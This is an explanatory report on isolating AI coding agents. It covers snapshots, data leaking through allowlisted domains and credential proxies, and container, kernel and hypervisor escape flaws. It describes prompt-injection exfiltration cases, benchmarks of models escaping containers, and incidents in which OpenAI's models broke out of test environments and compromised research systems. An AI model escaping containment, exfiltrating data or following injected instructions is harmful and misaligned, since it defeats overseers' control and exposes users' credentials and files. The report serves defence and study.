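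A snapshot preserves much more than a folder does. A Firecracker snapshot contains the memory of every running process, the disk and any open network connections, according to *Working with snapshots* from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A provider can use a snapshot to pause a session and continue it later. AWS began offering this for AI-generated code in 2026, in a service called Lambda MicroVMs. In the example in AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, a virtual machine pauses after 15 minutes without activity and resumes with its memory intact when the next request arrives. A session can last up to eight hours.

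This is convenient for a user who goes to lunch in the middle of a task, but it also writes the machine's memory to storage. If the agent has loaded a database password, the snapshot contains the password, even if no program saved it to a file. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), by engineers at AWS, points out that secrets a programmer chose to keep only in memory end up in storage this way. The paper proposes letting programs mark parts of memory for the kernel to erase before a snapshot. A simpler precaution is to load secrets only after the machine has started from its snapshot, but this doesn't help if the provider later pauses the session and takes another snapshot.

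### Clones that repeat random numbers

A provider can also start many virtual machines from one snapshot. The copies, called clones, don't have to start Linux or load their programs again. The AWS engineers report that restoring a Firecracker snapshot can take as little as 4 milliseconds. But each clone begins with the same memory, so values that are supposed to be random can be the same in every clone.

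Programs often get random numbers from a generator, a fixed calculation that starts from an unpredictable number called the seed. The generator keeps its current state in memory, and that state determines what comes next. Suppose a company prepares a sandbox for its customers:

1. A program in the virtual machine seeds its generator.
2. The company takes a snapshot and starts two clones, each for a different customer.
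3. The program in each clone asks its generator for a new secret key.
4. Both generators are in the same state, so they can produce the same key.

Each customer then has a key that protects the other's data. Repetition can also do harm when the value isn't secret. Some common encryption methods need a number that a program never uses twice with the same key, and repeating it breaks their security. If two clones generate the same request ID, a service may confuse one customer's records with another's.

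Linux's own random number generator can avoid repeating its output across cloned virtual machines. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies that the hypervisor gives each virtual machine an identifier, which changes when someone clones the machine or restores it to an earlier state. When Linux detects the change, it adds fresh randomness. However, *#snapsafe* (Chalios, 2022) notes that other generators and existing identification numbers stay the same in every clone. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* offers no general solution for programs that keep their own generators, and advises against using those generators before the snapshot.

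AWS tells its customers to create keys and identification numbers only after a clone has started. It also supplies a modified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that works safely with snapshots. These measures depend on whoever prepares the snapshot knowing which programs have already generated keys or identification numbers, because a key created during preparation is the same in every clone, however good the random number generator was.

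### What a second kernel costs

Each virtual machine needs its own kernel and a share of the host's memory. Firecracker adds a few megabytes of overhead to the memory the guest uses, which may be several gigabytes for a large build. gVisor can take memory from the host and return it as the sandbox's needs change, which makes it cheaper for a provider with many mostly idle sandboxes.

Developers also lose some convenience. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five virtual-machine sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, using 23 tests of what a developer could do in them. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the study's own design, passed 19, and the other three passed 12. According to the study, the results cover only the obstacles it tested, and the products have different purposes. A developer whose usual tools don't work in a sandbox may go back to running the agent without one.

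Many companies install security software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious processes and file access. This software can't inspect what runs inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears on the host as a single hypervisor process. An ordinary container's processes remain visible to the host. gVisor keeps the processes it sandboxes out of the host's process list, but it has its own monitoring feature.

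Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. If a malicious package in the virtual machine starts copying files from the workspace, security software may not raise an alarm, and administrators may find out only when they read the logs.

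## Data that leaves through permitted files and connections

A sandbox can work as designed and still let the user's data leak. An agent usually needs a folder to work in, at least one network destination and often a credential. Each of these is an opening that an attacker who can steer the agent can use without finding a flaw in the kernel or the hypervisor. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, argues that isolation without limits on outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences". Tuttle writes for Vercel, a cloud company whose sandboxes include a firewall, so the argument suits the company, but several incidents support it.

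### An upload to Anthropic's own servers

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved sites. The approved list has to include the address of Anthropic's servers, because Cowork can't work without the model. Anthropic reports that an outside party showed how someone could steal files through that address.

The theft began with a malicious file in the user's workspace, which contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file storage service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its allowlist. The virtual machine still kept Claude away from the rest of the computer, but the attacker only wanted the files in the workspace.

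Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that domain, rather than as a place Claude can safely contact, which was its earlier view. Suppose the developer with the example laptop approves a code-hosting site so that the agent can download a library. The site also accepts code uploads and comments from any account, including an attacker's. A list of domain names can't allow downloads while blocking uploads, or limit the agent to the developer's account.

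To fix the problem, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to Anthropic's servers. It allows only those that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so it rejects requests that use a key an attacker has planted in a file. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

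This fix works because Anthropic issues the tokens and knows which one each session should use. It doesn't help with other sites on an allowlist. Protecting the code-hosting site in the same way would require a rule that recognises the developer's account there.

### What domain allowlists miss

Vercel Sandbox runs customers' code in Firecracker virtual machines and filters the machines' traffic with a firewall on the host that code inside them can't switch off. By default, the firewall allows connections to the whole internet. Customers can instead block all connections or list the domains they want to allow.

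When a program opens an encrypted connection to a website, it normally gives the site's name before the encryption starts. For most permitted sites, Vercel's firewall checks only this name and doesn't decrypt what follows. But one hosting network may serve thousands of unrelated sites, and the encrypted request can name a different one. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* says that some networks accept this mismatch, though many reject it, and advises customers to approve specific domain names whose servers host nothing else.

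Data can also leave before a program connects to a site. The program first has to look up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS), and the name it looks up can carry information to whoever runs that domain's DNS server. Docker Sandboxes checked web connections against its allowlist but forwarded every name lookup, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), a June 2026 entry in a public database of software flaws. A program in the sandbox could leak data this way to a domain it had no permission to contact. Vercel's firewall filters lookups if the customer lists permitted domains, but leaves them unrestricted if the customer permits only ranges of numerical addresses, even private ones.

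In October 2026, the security startup AIR announced a flaw that let data leave Vercel Sandbox through an approved server. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the flaw involved how servers handle digital certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity. AIR's researchers showed that a specially made certificate could cause an approved server to contact an attacker's server and pass on information. The sandbox never connected to the attacker's server, so only permitted traffic passed through its firewall.

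AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the leak very hard to patch. According to Hoffman, Vercel said it needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out, partly because the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time. Customers who block all traffic are not exposed, and for others the risk presumably depends on whether any server they have approved handles certificates this way.

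In a contest that ended on 1 September, six weeks before AIR's announcement, Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million in total for ways to break out of the sandbox, obtain credentials held outside it or reach destinations the customer hadn't approved. Either nobody reported this flaw during the contest or Vercel hadn't yet found a way to fix it.

An approved server can also have an ordinary software flaw. GitLab (2026) notes that in July 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet through a flaw in a package proxy on its sandbox's allowlist.

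Customers can reduce these risks by approving less. Tuttle recommends, for example, permitting one storage area instead of a whole cloud network, and allowing package downloads only during set-up, before any generated code runs. Vercel's firewall can also allow only certain pages and types of request on a site. A rule that selects certain requests doesn't block the others, so the customer has to add a final rule that rejects whatever the earlier ones didn't match (Vercel gives an example).

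The developer also has to know in advance which connections a task needs. That is easier for a company that runs the same job thousands of times than for someone who asks an agent to fix a different problem every hour.

### A credential that Claude sent out

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, Claude had access to an employee's cloud credentials and an open connection, and it sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs. The phishing email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run something, and it included a prompt to paste into Claude Code.

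The model almost never recognised this request as harmful. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. All the runs used one prompt that a security researcher had written to succeed, so the result doesn't show how often phishing works against Claude in general.

The company concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked. A limit on file access could have kept Claude from reading the credentials, and a limit on network access could have blocked the message that contained them.

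After the exercise, staff shared the prompt on Slack, the company's chat service, until someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack and might follow it. The team added distinctive text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Keeping credentials outside

A credential proxy, like the one behind Claude Code's placeholders, lets an agent submit a change to the company's code-hosting service without holding the token. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and adds the real token to requests going to the right service. It must decrypt and re-encrypt each of these requests, which it can do because the sandbox accepts certificates the proxy issues.

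Docker Sandboxes and Vercel Sandbox work roughly this way. Cloudflare announced a similar feature in April 2026 in *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*. Vercel creates a separate issuer of these certificates for each sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops.

This would have prevented the theft in Anthropic's exercise. It also keeps the credential out of crash dumps and snapshots of the virtual machine. An attacker can use a stolen token from another computer, but one who depends on the proxy has to work through the sandbox and loses access when the sandbox stops.

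But while the sandbox is running, the agent can still misuse the access that the token provides. If the token allows its holder to delete projects, a malicious package can send a deletion request and the proxy will add the token. The package can also read private code through the service and send it out by any other available route. Vercel warns that data can leave through a permitted domain unless the customer also restricts the permissions attached to the connection. The token should therefore allow only what the task needs. The proxy can limit access further, for instance by adding the token when the agent submits results but not when it tries to read other data.

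Credential proxies also don't work with every kind of connection. Vercel's firewall can permit a connection to a Postgres database but can't add a password to that connection. If the database requires a password, the password presumably has to be inside the sandbox.

For two and a half months, the proxy in Docker Sandboxes could send credentials to the wrong server. Users can install kits, which are packaged agent configurations that other people may have written. From version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, the user had to approve a kit's request for a credential. Docker Sandboxes recorded which domains the user had approved but never checked that list again. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) explains that after one approval, a later version of the kit could name a different server, and the proxy would send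 the real key there without asking the user.

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a dummy key. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November, and nobody had reported an attack by then. A stolen key could do damage well beyond one project, because by default every sandbox on the machine uses the same stored keys. Kennedy also found that the log recorded the connection as allowed but did not show that the proxy had added a key. Anyone who used third-party kits with the affected versions therefore can't use that log to rule out a theft, and has reason to replace the keys.

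Kennedy scored the flaw 6.9 out of 10 on the current severity scale and Docker scored it 5.6, both medium. Most of the harm to a user is to the account behind the stolen key, and The Hacker News reports that Kennedy and Docker disagreed over whether to count it.

In both this case and the Cowork disclosure, the failure was in newer code that controlled what could pass through the virtual machine's boundary, not in the virtual machine itself. Anthropic reports that across its products, established hypervisors and kernel filters worked but the company's own additions had flaws. It also warns that an outside tool can change after the user has approved it, as a Docker kit could.

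### Files that other programs trust

A coding agent's sandbox normally lets the agent write to the project folder, where many files affect what other programs do. For example, some set how a code editor builds the project, and others contain commands that git runs. If the developer opens the project in an editor outside the sandbox, the editor may act on files the agent wrote, and anything it runs as a result has the full access of the developer's account.

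In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe seven ways to cross the boundaries of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's code editor Antigravity. They found the seven over several months at Pillar Security, which published the series in July 2026.

| Product | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The agent could alter a project's copy of Python, which an editor extension then ran outside the sandbox | Fixed |
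| Cursor | Rules based on file locations missed some git settings, and the editor's git extension acted on them | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The agent could write hooks that ran outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The agent could write a task file that the editor later ran | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | The Seatbelt profile allowed everything except listed actions, and the list was incomplete | Google lowered the severity |
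| Codex | The agent program treated a git command as safe because of its name, without considering its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a reward |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Sandboxed commands could use Docker's service, which runs outside the sandbox | Pillar lists it as fixed; OpenAI did not class it as a vulnerability needing a CVE entry |

In the first four cases, the agent wrote a file where it had permission to write, and a program outside the sandbox later ran something because of it. The other three differ somewhat. The Docker finding, for instance, involves a program that already runs with wide access and does work for anyone who can connect to it. Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something, which seems slightly overstated.

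OpenAI agreed that Codex should not have allowed the use of Docker's service but said the problem depended on the user's configuration. It paid for the report, marked it as informational and declined to assign it a number in the public catalogue of flaws, according to Pillar Security's *One Docker Socket to Rule Them All*. Pillar had turned on Codex's network access, which is off by default, for the test.

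The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch the two Antigravity flaws. Google considered them difficult to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a project containing a prompt injection. These conditions do make a successful attack less likely, but the need for a prompt injection is a weak reason to leave a gap in a sandbox. Developers often open other people's projects, and a sandbox is mainly meant to limit the damage once an agent has followed a bad instruction.

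Makers of agents can block writes to files known to cause code to run, as Claude Code does for its settings and for the scripts that git runs automatically. But such a list is hard to complete because it has to include every relevant file for every program that might open the project. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for approval when an agent creates or changes this kind of automation, and running the editor's helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. They also propose recording which files the agent wrote and which programs later read them. Pillar sells a product that does this.

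A developer who doesn't want to rely on the agent's maker can have the agent work on a copy of the project and review its changes before opening them in an ordinary editor. This takes time, and a reviewer may skip a settings file to get to the code. Memory files can similarly carry an instruction from one session to the next, but the agent, rather than the editor, later acts on it.

### Settings that took effect too early

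A stranger's project can contain harmful settings before any agent has touched it. Claude Code reads some of its settings from the project folder, so that everyone on a team can use the same ones. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, found three flaws in how it handled them. Both work for the security company Check Point, which disclosed the flaws to Anthropic over several months:

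- Project settings could include hooks. Claude Code asked a general question about whether to proceed in the folder, and then ran the hooks without asking about them specifically. Anthropic added a clearer warning by 26 August 2025.
- Project settings could approve the project's own tool servers in advance. The commands that start those servers ran before the user could answer the question. Anthropic fixed this on 22 September 2025.
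- Project settings could redirect Claude Code's requests to another server. Claude Code sent the user's Anthropic key with those requests, also before the user had answered. Anthropic fixed this on 28 December 2025.

The first two flaws let a project run commands on the developer's computer. The third could expose more than one person's data. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could give an attacker access to files that the victim's colleagues had uploaded to a shared area of Anthropic's service.

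Anthropic says three of the reports it received between mid-2025 and January 2026 involved code that ran before the user had consented. In its account of the most direct case, a hook ran before the prompt asking the user to accept the folder appeared, whereas Check Point's researchers saw their hook run after they had clicked to proceed. The difference matters little to a user who thought the prompt was about reading files. Anthropic responded by making the agent wait until the user has accepted the folder before reading or acting on its settings. It advises other agent developers to be as suspicious of a newly opened project as of a request from the internet.

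Waiting for consent protects users who refuse it, but users still have to decide whether to trust a project they may have just downloaded, and its settings files look like harmless background information. Donenfeld and Vanunu recommend reading these files before opening a project and reviewing changes to them as carefully as changes to code.

### Links out of a permitted folder

A symbolic link is a file that points to another location on the disk. When a program opens the link, the kernel normally opens whatever it points to. A link in the project folder might have a harmless-looking name and point to the cloud credential in the home directory.

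If a sandbox checks only where the link is, it will allow access to the credential because the link is inside the permitted folder. Anthropic therefore says that a sandbox has to follow a link before checking the location it leads to. In Cowork, a company's administrators can also restrict which folders employees may share with the virtual machine.

Sandboxes that hide files are less vulnerable to this. If the developer uses bubblewrap and leaves out the home directory, the kernel follows the link within the command's view of the disk and finds nothing. The risk is greater when a program outside the sandbox, such as the agent program's file-reading tool, opens files for the agent. That program has access to the whole disk, so it must correctly check where the link leads. The hard links that Docker warns about are harder to detect because they have no separate location to follow.

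### Limiting both files and network

Anthropic responded to its phishing exercise by limiting both files and network connections. The example laptop shows what can go wrong with only one of these limits. Suppose the agent reads library documentation containing a hidden instruction to find passwords and send them to an attacker. The table shows what could leave the laptop under four combinations of limits.

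| | The agent's commands can use all the developer's files | The agent's commands can use only the project folder |
|---|---|---|
| Any network connection | The cloud credential, the browser's files and the code can go to any server | The code and any passwords in the project can go to any server |
| Approved sites only | Nothing can go straight to the attacker's server, but secrets can leave by an indirect route | The code can leave only through an approved site or the model server |

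With the network open and files restricted, a command can't read the cloud credential directly. The attacker can still get the company's source code, and also the code-hosting token if the command inherited it as an environment variable. The open network may also provide a way around the file restriction. If a command can connect to a program on the laptop that opens files on request, it can get the credential through that program. Pillar's Docker finding was an example. Tuttle points out that even if the agent has nothing worth stealing, a command with an open network can search the company's internal network for other machines to attack.

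If a sandbox restricts the network but not file access, the agent can read the credential but can't send it to the attacker's server. The credential still reaches the model server and the transcript if a command prints it, and it can become public if a command saves it in a project that the developer later publishes.

The network limit is even weaker if commands can write to files outside the project. A command could change one of the shell's start-up files so that the attacker's code runs later, outside the sandbox and with a normal internet connection.

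There are exceptions, but few developers work under the conditions they require. An agent that works on public code in a disposable virtual machine, with no credentials, can leak little data through an open network, although it could still attack other computers. An agent whose model runs on the same laptop could read private files with fairly little risk if it had no network connection and couldn't write anything that another program would use.

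On the laptop, limiting either file access or network connections would probably have stopped the credential theft in Anthropic's exercise. With both limits, one can still protect the data if there is a mistake in the other. The Cowork theft succeeded despite both limits because the files were in the shared folder and the destination was on the allowlist. For work on confidential files, the developer can share only the files the task needs and approve no sites beyond the model server. The connection to that server must also accept only the developer's own login.

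## Flaws that let code out of a sandbox

Limits on files and connections protect the developer's data only while the agent's code stays inside the sandbox. Code can get out through a fault in any of five layers. The layer determines what the code can reach next and how to repair the fault.

| Layer | What goes wrong | What the code can then reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Someone gives the sandbox too much access | Whatever the setting exposes, sometimes the whole host | Correct the setting |
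| Container runtime, the program that sets up a container | It makes a mistake while using access that the container shouldn't have | Usually the whole host | Update the runtime |
| Host kernel | A flaw lets a program get past the kernel's checks | Every file and process on the host, including other containers | Update the kernel and restart |
| Hypervisor | It mishandles something the guest sends, for example to a simulated device | The memory of the program running the virtual machine, and often the whole host | Update the hypervisor and remove devices the guest doesn't need |
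| Supporting service | A program outside the sandbox does more for the agent than it should | Whatever that program can reach, such as the internet | Fix, restrict or remove the service |

### Configuration mistakes

A container can give code access to the host even if the container software has no flaws. For example, Docker has a "privileged" mode for containers that need direct access to hardware. This mode turns off many of the usual protections and exposes the host's disks, so code inside could read the cloud credential on the example laptop even if the developer never shared the home directory. Developers may also share the host's process list or a folder of system files to get a tool working. The container then runs normally, so they may forget to change the setting back.

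The security company Escape tested how easily agents exploit such mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by one of the company's researchers, describes 11 containers. Nine were misconfigured, and Escape had carefully locked down the other two, one of which ran under gVisor. Each agent had to read a file on the host. In the prompt, Escape told the agent that the exercise was authorised and that it would have to leave its container, but not how.

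Claude Opus 5.5 escaped from all nine faulty containers, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both escaped from the same eight. The cheaper Claude Haiku escaped from the five easiest at the first attempt, in under four minutes and for less than 30 cents. No model escaped from either of the two hardened containers.

The results for the faulty containers are convincing, because even a cheap model got out of most of them. The evidence for the hardened ones is weaker. Escape made 63 runs, each with a $2 budget, and each hardened container apparently faced only about six attempts. If the agents had a one in three chance of escaping each time, all six attempts would still fail about 9% of the time. Escape also has an interest in the subject because it sells security products, though its finding that free changes to settings stopped every attack does not obviously promote them.

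### The runc flaws of November 2025

The container tools Docker, Podman and Kubernetes all use a runtime called runc by default, according to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025). runc sets up a container's namespaces and mounts, then starts the first program inside. It usually does this as root on the host, so a mistake during set-up can give the container some of root's privileges.

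In *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, Sarai (2025) announced three such flaws on 5 November on behalf of runc's maintainers. In each case, runc didn't check carefully enough which files it was mounting or writing to. A malicious container could use any of the three to change protected kernel settings and take over the host.

An attacker could also cause harm without going that far. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025) lists crashing the host and revealing information about it as possible results of one of the flaws. runc normally hides the contents of certain system files from containers, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025) explains that some of these files contain sensitive information about the host.

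All three attacks required a container with unusual mount settings, which a malicious image or build file could supply. An agent that only ran commands in a container built from a trusted image could not have used them. The risk was greater for an agent that could build containers. If a developer had asked it to try out a stranger's project on a Linux laptop, the project's build file could have attacked the laptop during the build. On a Mac, the attack would ordinarily have reached only the virtual machine in which Docker runs its containers and any folders the developer had shared with it.

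Versions 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 of runc fix the flaws, as does a test release, 1.4.0-rc.3. The fixes took more than 20 patches. Some patches address several flaws, so Sarai advised people to install a whole release instead of choosing patches. On 16 October, almost three weeks before the public announcement, the maintainers notified companies that distribute runc.

People who couldn't update immediately could reduce the risk in other ways. Two of the flaws don't work if the container uses a user namespace where its root user isn't root on the host, and running runc without root prevents most of the damage from the third. Docker does neither by default. Linux's optional security modules were less reliable because one of the flaws let attackers bypass their rules.

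Switching to another runtime would not necessarily have helped. Sarai contacted the developers of several other runtimes and understood that two, crun and youki, had similar flaws. The developers of LXC, another container system, don't treat such problems as security flaws because they consider containers without user namespaces insecure anyway. One of the runc flaws was a more sophisticated version of a problem from 2019. The maintainers had fixed that problem narrowly and were still working on a broader solution when researchers reported the new one.

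### Flaws in the host's kernel

Because containers share the host's kernel, a kernel flaw can expose all of them, however carefully the developer has set them up. Dirty Pipe, a kernel flaw disclosed in 2022, let a program overwrite files it had permission only to read. An attacker who overwrites the right file can gain root privileges. Updating the kernel fixes such a flaw, but the update normally takes effect only after a restart, which people tend to put off when they have work open.

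Kernel flaws can also affect virtual machines. In 2026, Tencent reported a flaw in vhost, a part of Linux that handles devices for virtual machines. According to Help Net Security, the flaw had existed for about nine years. It could let an ordinary user become root and, in one type of setup, let a virtual machine write to the memory of the QEMU process on the host. Tencent found it with the help of an AI system that searches for kernel flaws.

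Configuration mattered here too. On four of the five Linux versions Tencent tested, ordinary users could reach the flaw only because the system gave everyone access to a device that few needed. Restricting that access would have kept ordinary users from reaching the flaw on those systems, even before anyone knew about it.

### Measuring escapes from containers

The UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench to test how well models can exploit weaknesses like these. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers deliberately added. Four tasks involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the runtime or its settings, and six involve the kernel.

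The model controls a command line inside a container and has to read a file outside the container. Both the container and the file are in a virtual machine, so a model that succeeds is still separated from the researchers' own systems. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and two others checked the ratings. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 should take a professional less than half an hour.

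Each model had five attempts at each task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually solved the easy tasks. At level 3, both succeeded in 40% of attempts (95% confidence interval 26 to 56%), and neither solved any task at level 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about $1.

Some of the differences between models may reflect willingness as well as skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. But in 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget, whereas Opus 4.5 never stopped early.

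The scores were soon out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. The researchers let it process up to 40 times as much text per attempt as the earlier models, so the improvement isn't entirely due to the model. It failed 14 times, each time after the sandbox had stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues attribute such crashes to the models' own attacks and count them as failures, because a crash in a real service would attract attention and stop the agent.

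The benchmark estimates how often a model escapes when a weakness exists, the model tries to use it and nobody intervenes. Its figures don't measure the chance that an agent will escape from a patched and monitored system. The researchers made sure that every container had a weakness, told the model to escape and gave it root inside the container for most tasks. Nobody was watching for suspicious activity, so the model didn't need to avoid detection.

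Suppose 5% of a company's containers have a level 3 weakness and an agent tries to escape in one session out of 1,000. If 40% of attempts on weak containers succeed, the chance of an escape in any session is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.40, or one in 50,000. The 40% comes from the benchmark, but the other two numbers are invented, and a company would have to estimate them from its own systems. At this rate, a company with 100,000 sessions a day would have about two escapes a day unless its monitoring stopped them.

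The benchmark may also underestimate some risks, because the models used a simple agent program without web search and the tasks didn't test whether they could find unknown flaws. During development, models found four unintended ways out. Two of these used default logins that the researchers had left in the virtual machines and then removed. A developer setting up a container in a hurry could make the same mistake.

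Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker containers as insufficient by default. An attacker who uses prompt injection no longer needs to know how to escape a container, because they could tell the agent to look for a way out, and a strong model might find and exploit an unpatched flaw by itself.

Marchand and colleagues report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that a container alone is generally not a strong enough security boundary. The centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges the code doesn't need.

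### How well virtual machines hold

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports that an agent escaped three times from a QEMU virtual machine on a Linux computer. The third escape was from the newest version of QEMU with only the necessary features. Three months earlier, in May 2026, Anthropic had described the hypervisors, gVisor and kernel filters in its products as dependable.

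Dinaburg, who works for the security company Trail of Bits, asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, to escape from a virtual machine as part of a contest. The agent had full control of the virtual machine and worked for hours at a time with little guidance. When an attempt froze the whole computer, Dinaburg restarted it. The computer ran an older version of Debian Linux and at first lacked some available updates.

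Anthropic was describing products that people use for ordinary work. A user who asks Claude Cowork to tidy a folder gives it no reason to spend 12 hours attacking the hypervisor. Cowork also uses the hypervisors built into macOS and Windows, which Dinaburg didn't test. If an agent repeatedly froze the servers behind claude.ai, Anthropic's staff would presumably investigate instead of restarting the servers and letting the agent continue.

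So the two reports don't contradict each other, but neither shows how safe a virtual machine is. Anthropic could report only the failures it knew about, and components that have held up in everyday use may still fail against a determined attacker. It also hasn't said what kind of sandbox Claude models escaped from to finish a task. Dinaburg tested one computer and one hypervisor, so the result doesn't give an escape rate or show that the same attacks would work against Firecracker, which has far fewer devices than QEMU.

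Later evidence from OpenAI makes it less likely that the result was specific to Dinaburg's computer. The company had its strongest models attack the environments where it trains new ones. The findings, published in October 2026 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate.

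Dinaburg recommends treating an agent with this much skill like a patient, well-equipped human intruder. That would be excessive for most office work, but it is sensible for anyone who asks an agent to look for security flaws, because such an agent is able to attack its sandbox and is already doing a similar task.

### A shared service as the way out

In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment through a shared service for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

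According to OpenAI's technical report, each training or evaluation job had its own container, and OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container. Depending on the job, an agent might have a command line, a browser and a way to install software. OpenAI ran internal copies of public package sites so that containers wouldn't contact those sites directly. Some jobs could also fetch web pages through a cache with central rules. For the hacking tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do.

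Agents can send requests to a package service of this kind, and the service can download from the internet. A flaw in the service can therefore give an agent the service's own access, and strengthening the container doesn't fix that flaw.

Jason Keirstead, an executive at the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says it was balancing security against usefulness, because some jobs needed packages or web pages. Keirstead's objection is strongest for jobs whose packages OpenAI could have installed before the agent started, and weaker for open-ended work, where an agent may need another library partway through.

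### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI's plan after the incident assumes that an attacker may take over any single job, service or machine. It includes these changes for high-risk or untrusted work:

- Code from the model has to run in a sandbox with its own virtual machine.
- Two separate layers of controls limit the network. One is at the sandbox, and the other is in the surrounding cluster of servers. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised job or service from changing its own limits.
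- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that jobs can still contact.

With these changes, the cluster's network controls should still apply to an agent that took over a package service. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, decoys that raise an alarm when used. An agent doing its assigned work has no reason to use a decoy, so these alarms should be easier to interpret than most.

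OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes further measures, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) summarises in Japanese. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep testing these barriers. OpenAI also monitors all use of its most advanced models in research, and if it detects that one has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

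In September, a mistake in the DNS configuration let an agent that OpenAI was training contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and blocked the route in two independent layers.

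OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. It doesn't rely on each researcher to build a stop function into their own program, and if the central system fails, the models' output stops too. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. People also have to act on the warnings they get. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs before the July incident and failed to act on them.

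OpenAI's strictest containment applies only to research. Before a public release, employees use a new model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. At that stage OpenAI relies more on filters, monitoring and the model's training. After release, a developer who runs Codex on a laptop has whatever sandbox the laptop provides, without the barriers around OpenAI's training cluster.

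### Preparing for an escape

Fast updates are the easiest defence, because they remove the known flaws that an agent can look up. The developer needs to update the kernel, the hypervisor, the container runtime and the libraries they use, then restart the computer. Regular operating system updates may not be enough. Dinaburg found that Debian 12 still lacked some fixes that the original developers had published, in one case for a flaw they hadn't labelled as a security problem. A newer version usually receives such fixes sooner.

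Removing devices and services from a sandbox also removes their unreported flaws, which updates don't fix. Firecracker offers few devices for this reason. If the developer installs the project's packages beforehand, the agent may not need a package service. The remaining components can still have flaws, as Dinaburg's final test showed.

Several boundaries are better than one if they fail for different reasons. If an attacker has a one in 100 chance of getting through each of two boundaries, and the chances are independent, the chance of getting through both is one in 10,000. In practice, the chances are seldom fully independent. Two containers, one inside the other, share a kernel, so one kernel flaw may defeat both. An attacker can also get past both boundaries through a service that both allow the agent to use. A container, the virtual machine it runs in and a firewall on separate hardware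 share fewer weaknesses.

The developer can also make an escape less harmful by choosing a host with nothing valuable on it. On the example laptop, an agent that got out of its virtual machine could find the cloud credential, the browser's logins and the second agent's transcripts. On a rented server that the developer uses for one project and then deletes, it would find little besides the project, which it could already read. But the agent could still reach other systems if the server held a login that controls the rest of the cloud account or was connected to the company's internal network.

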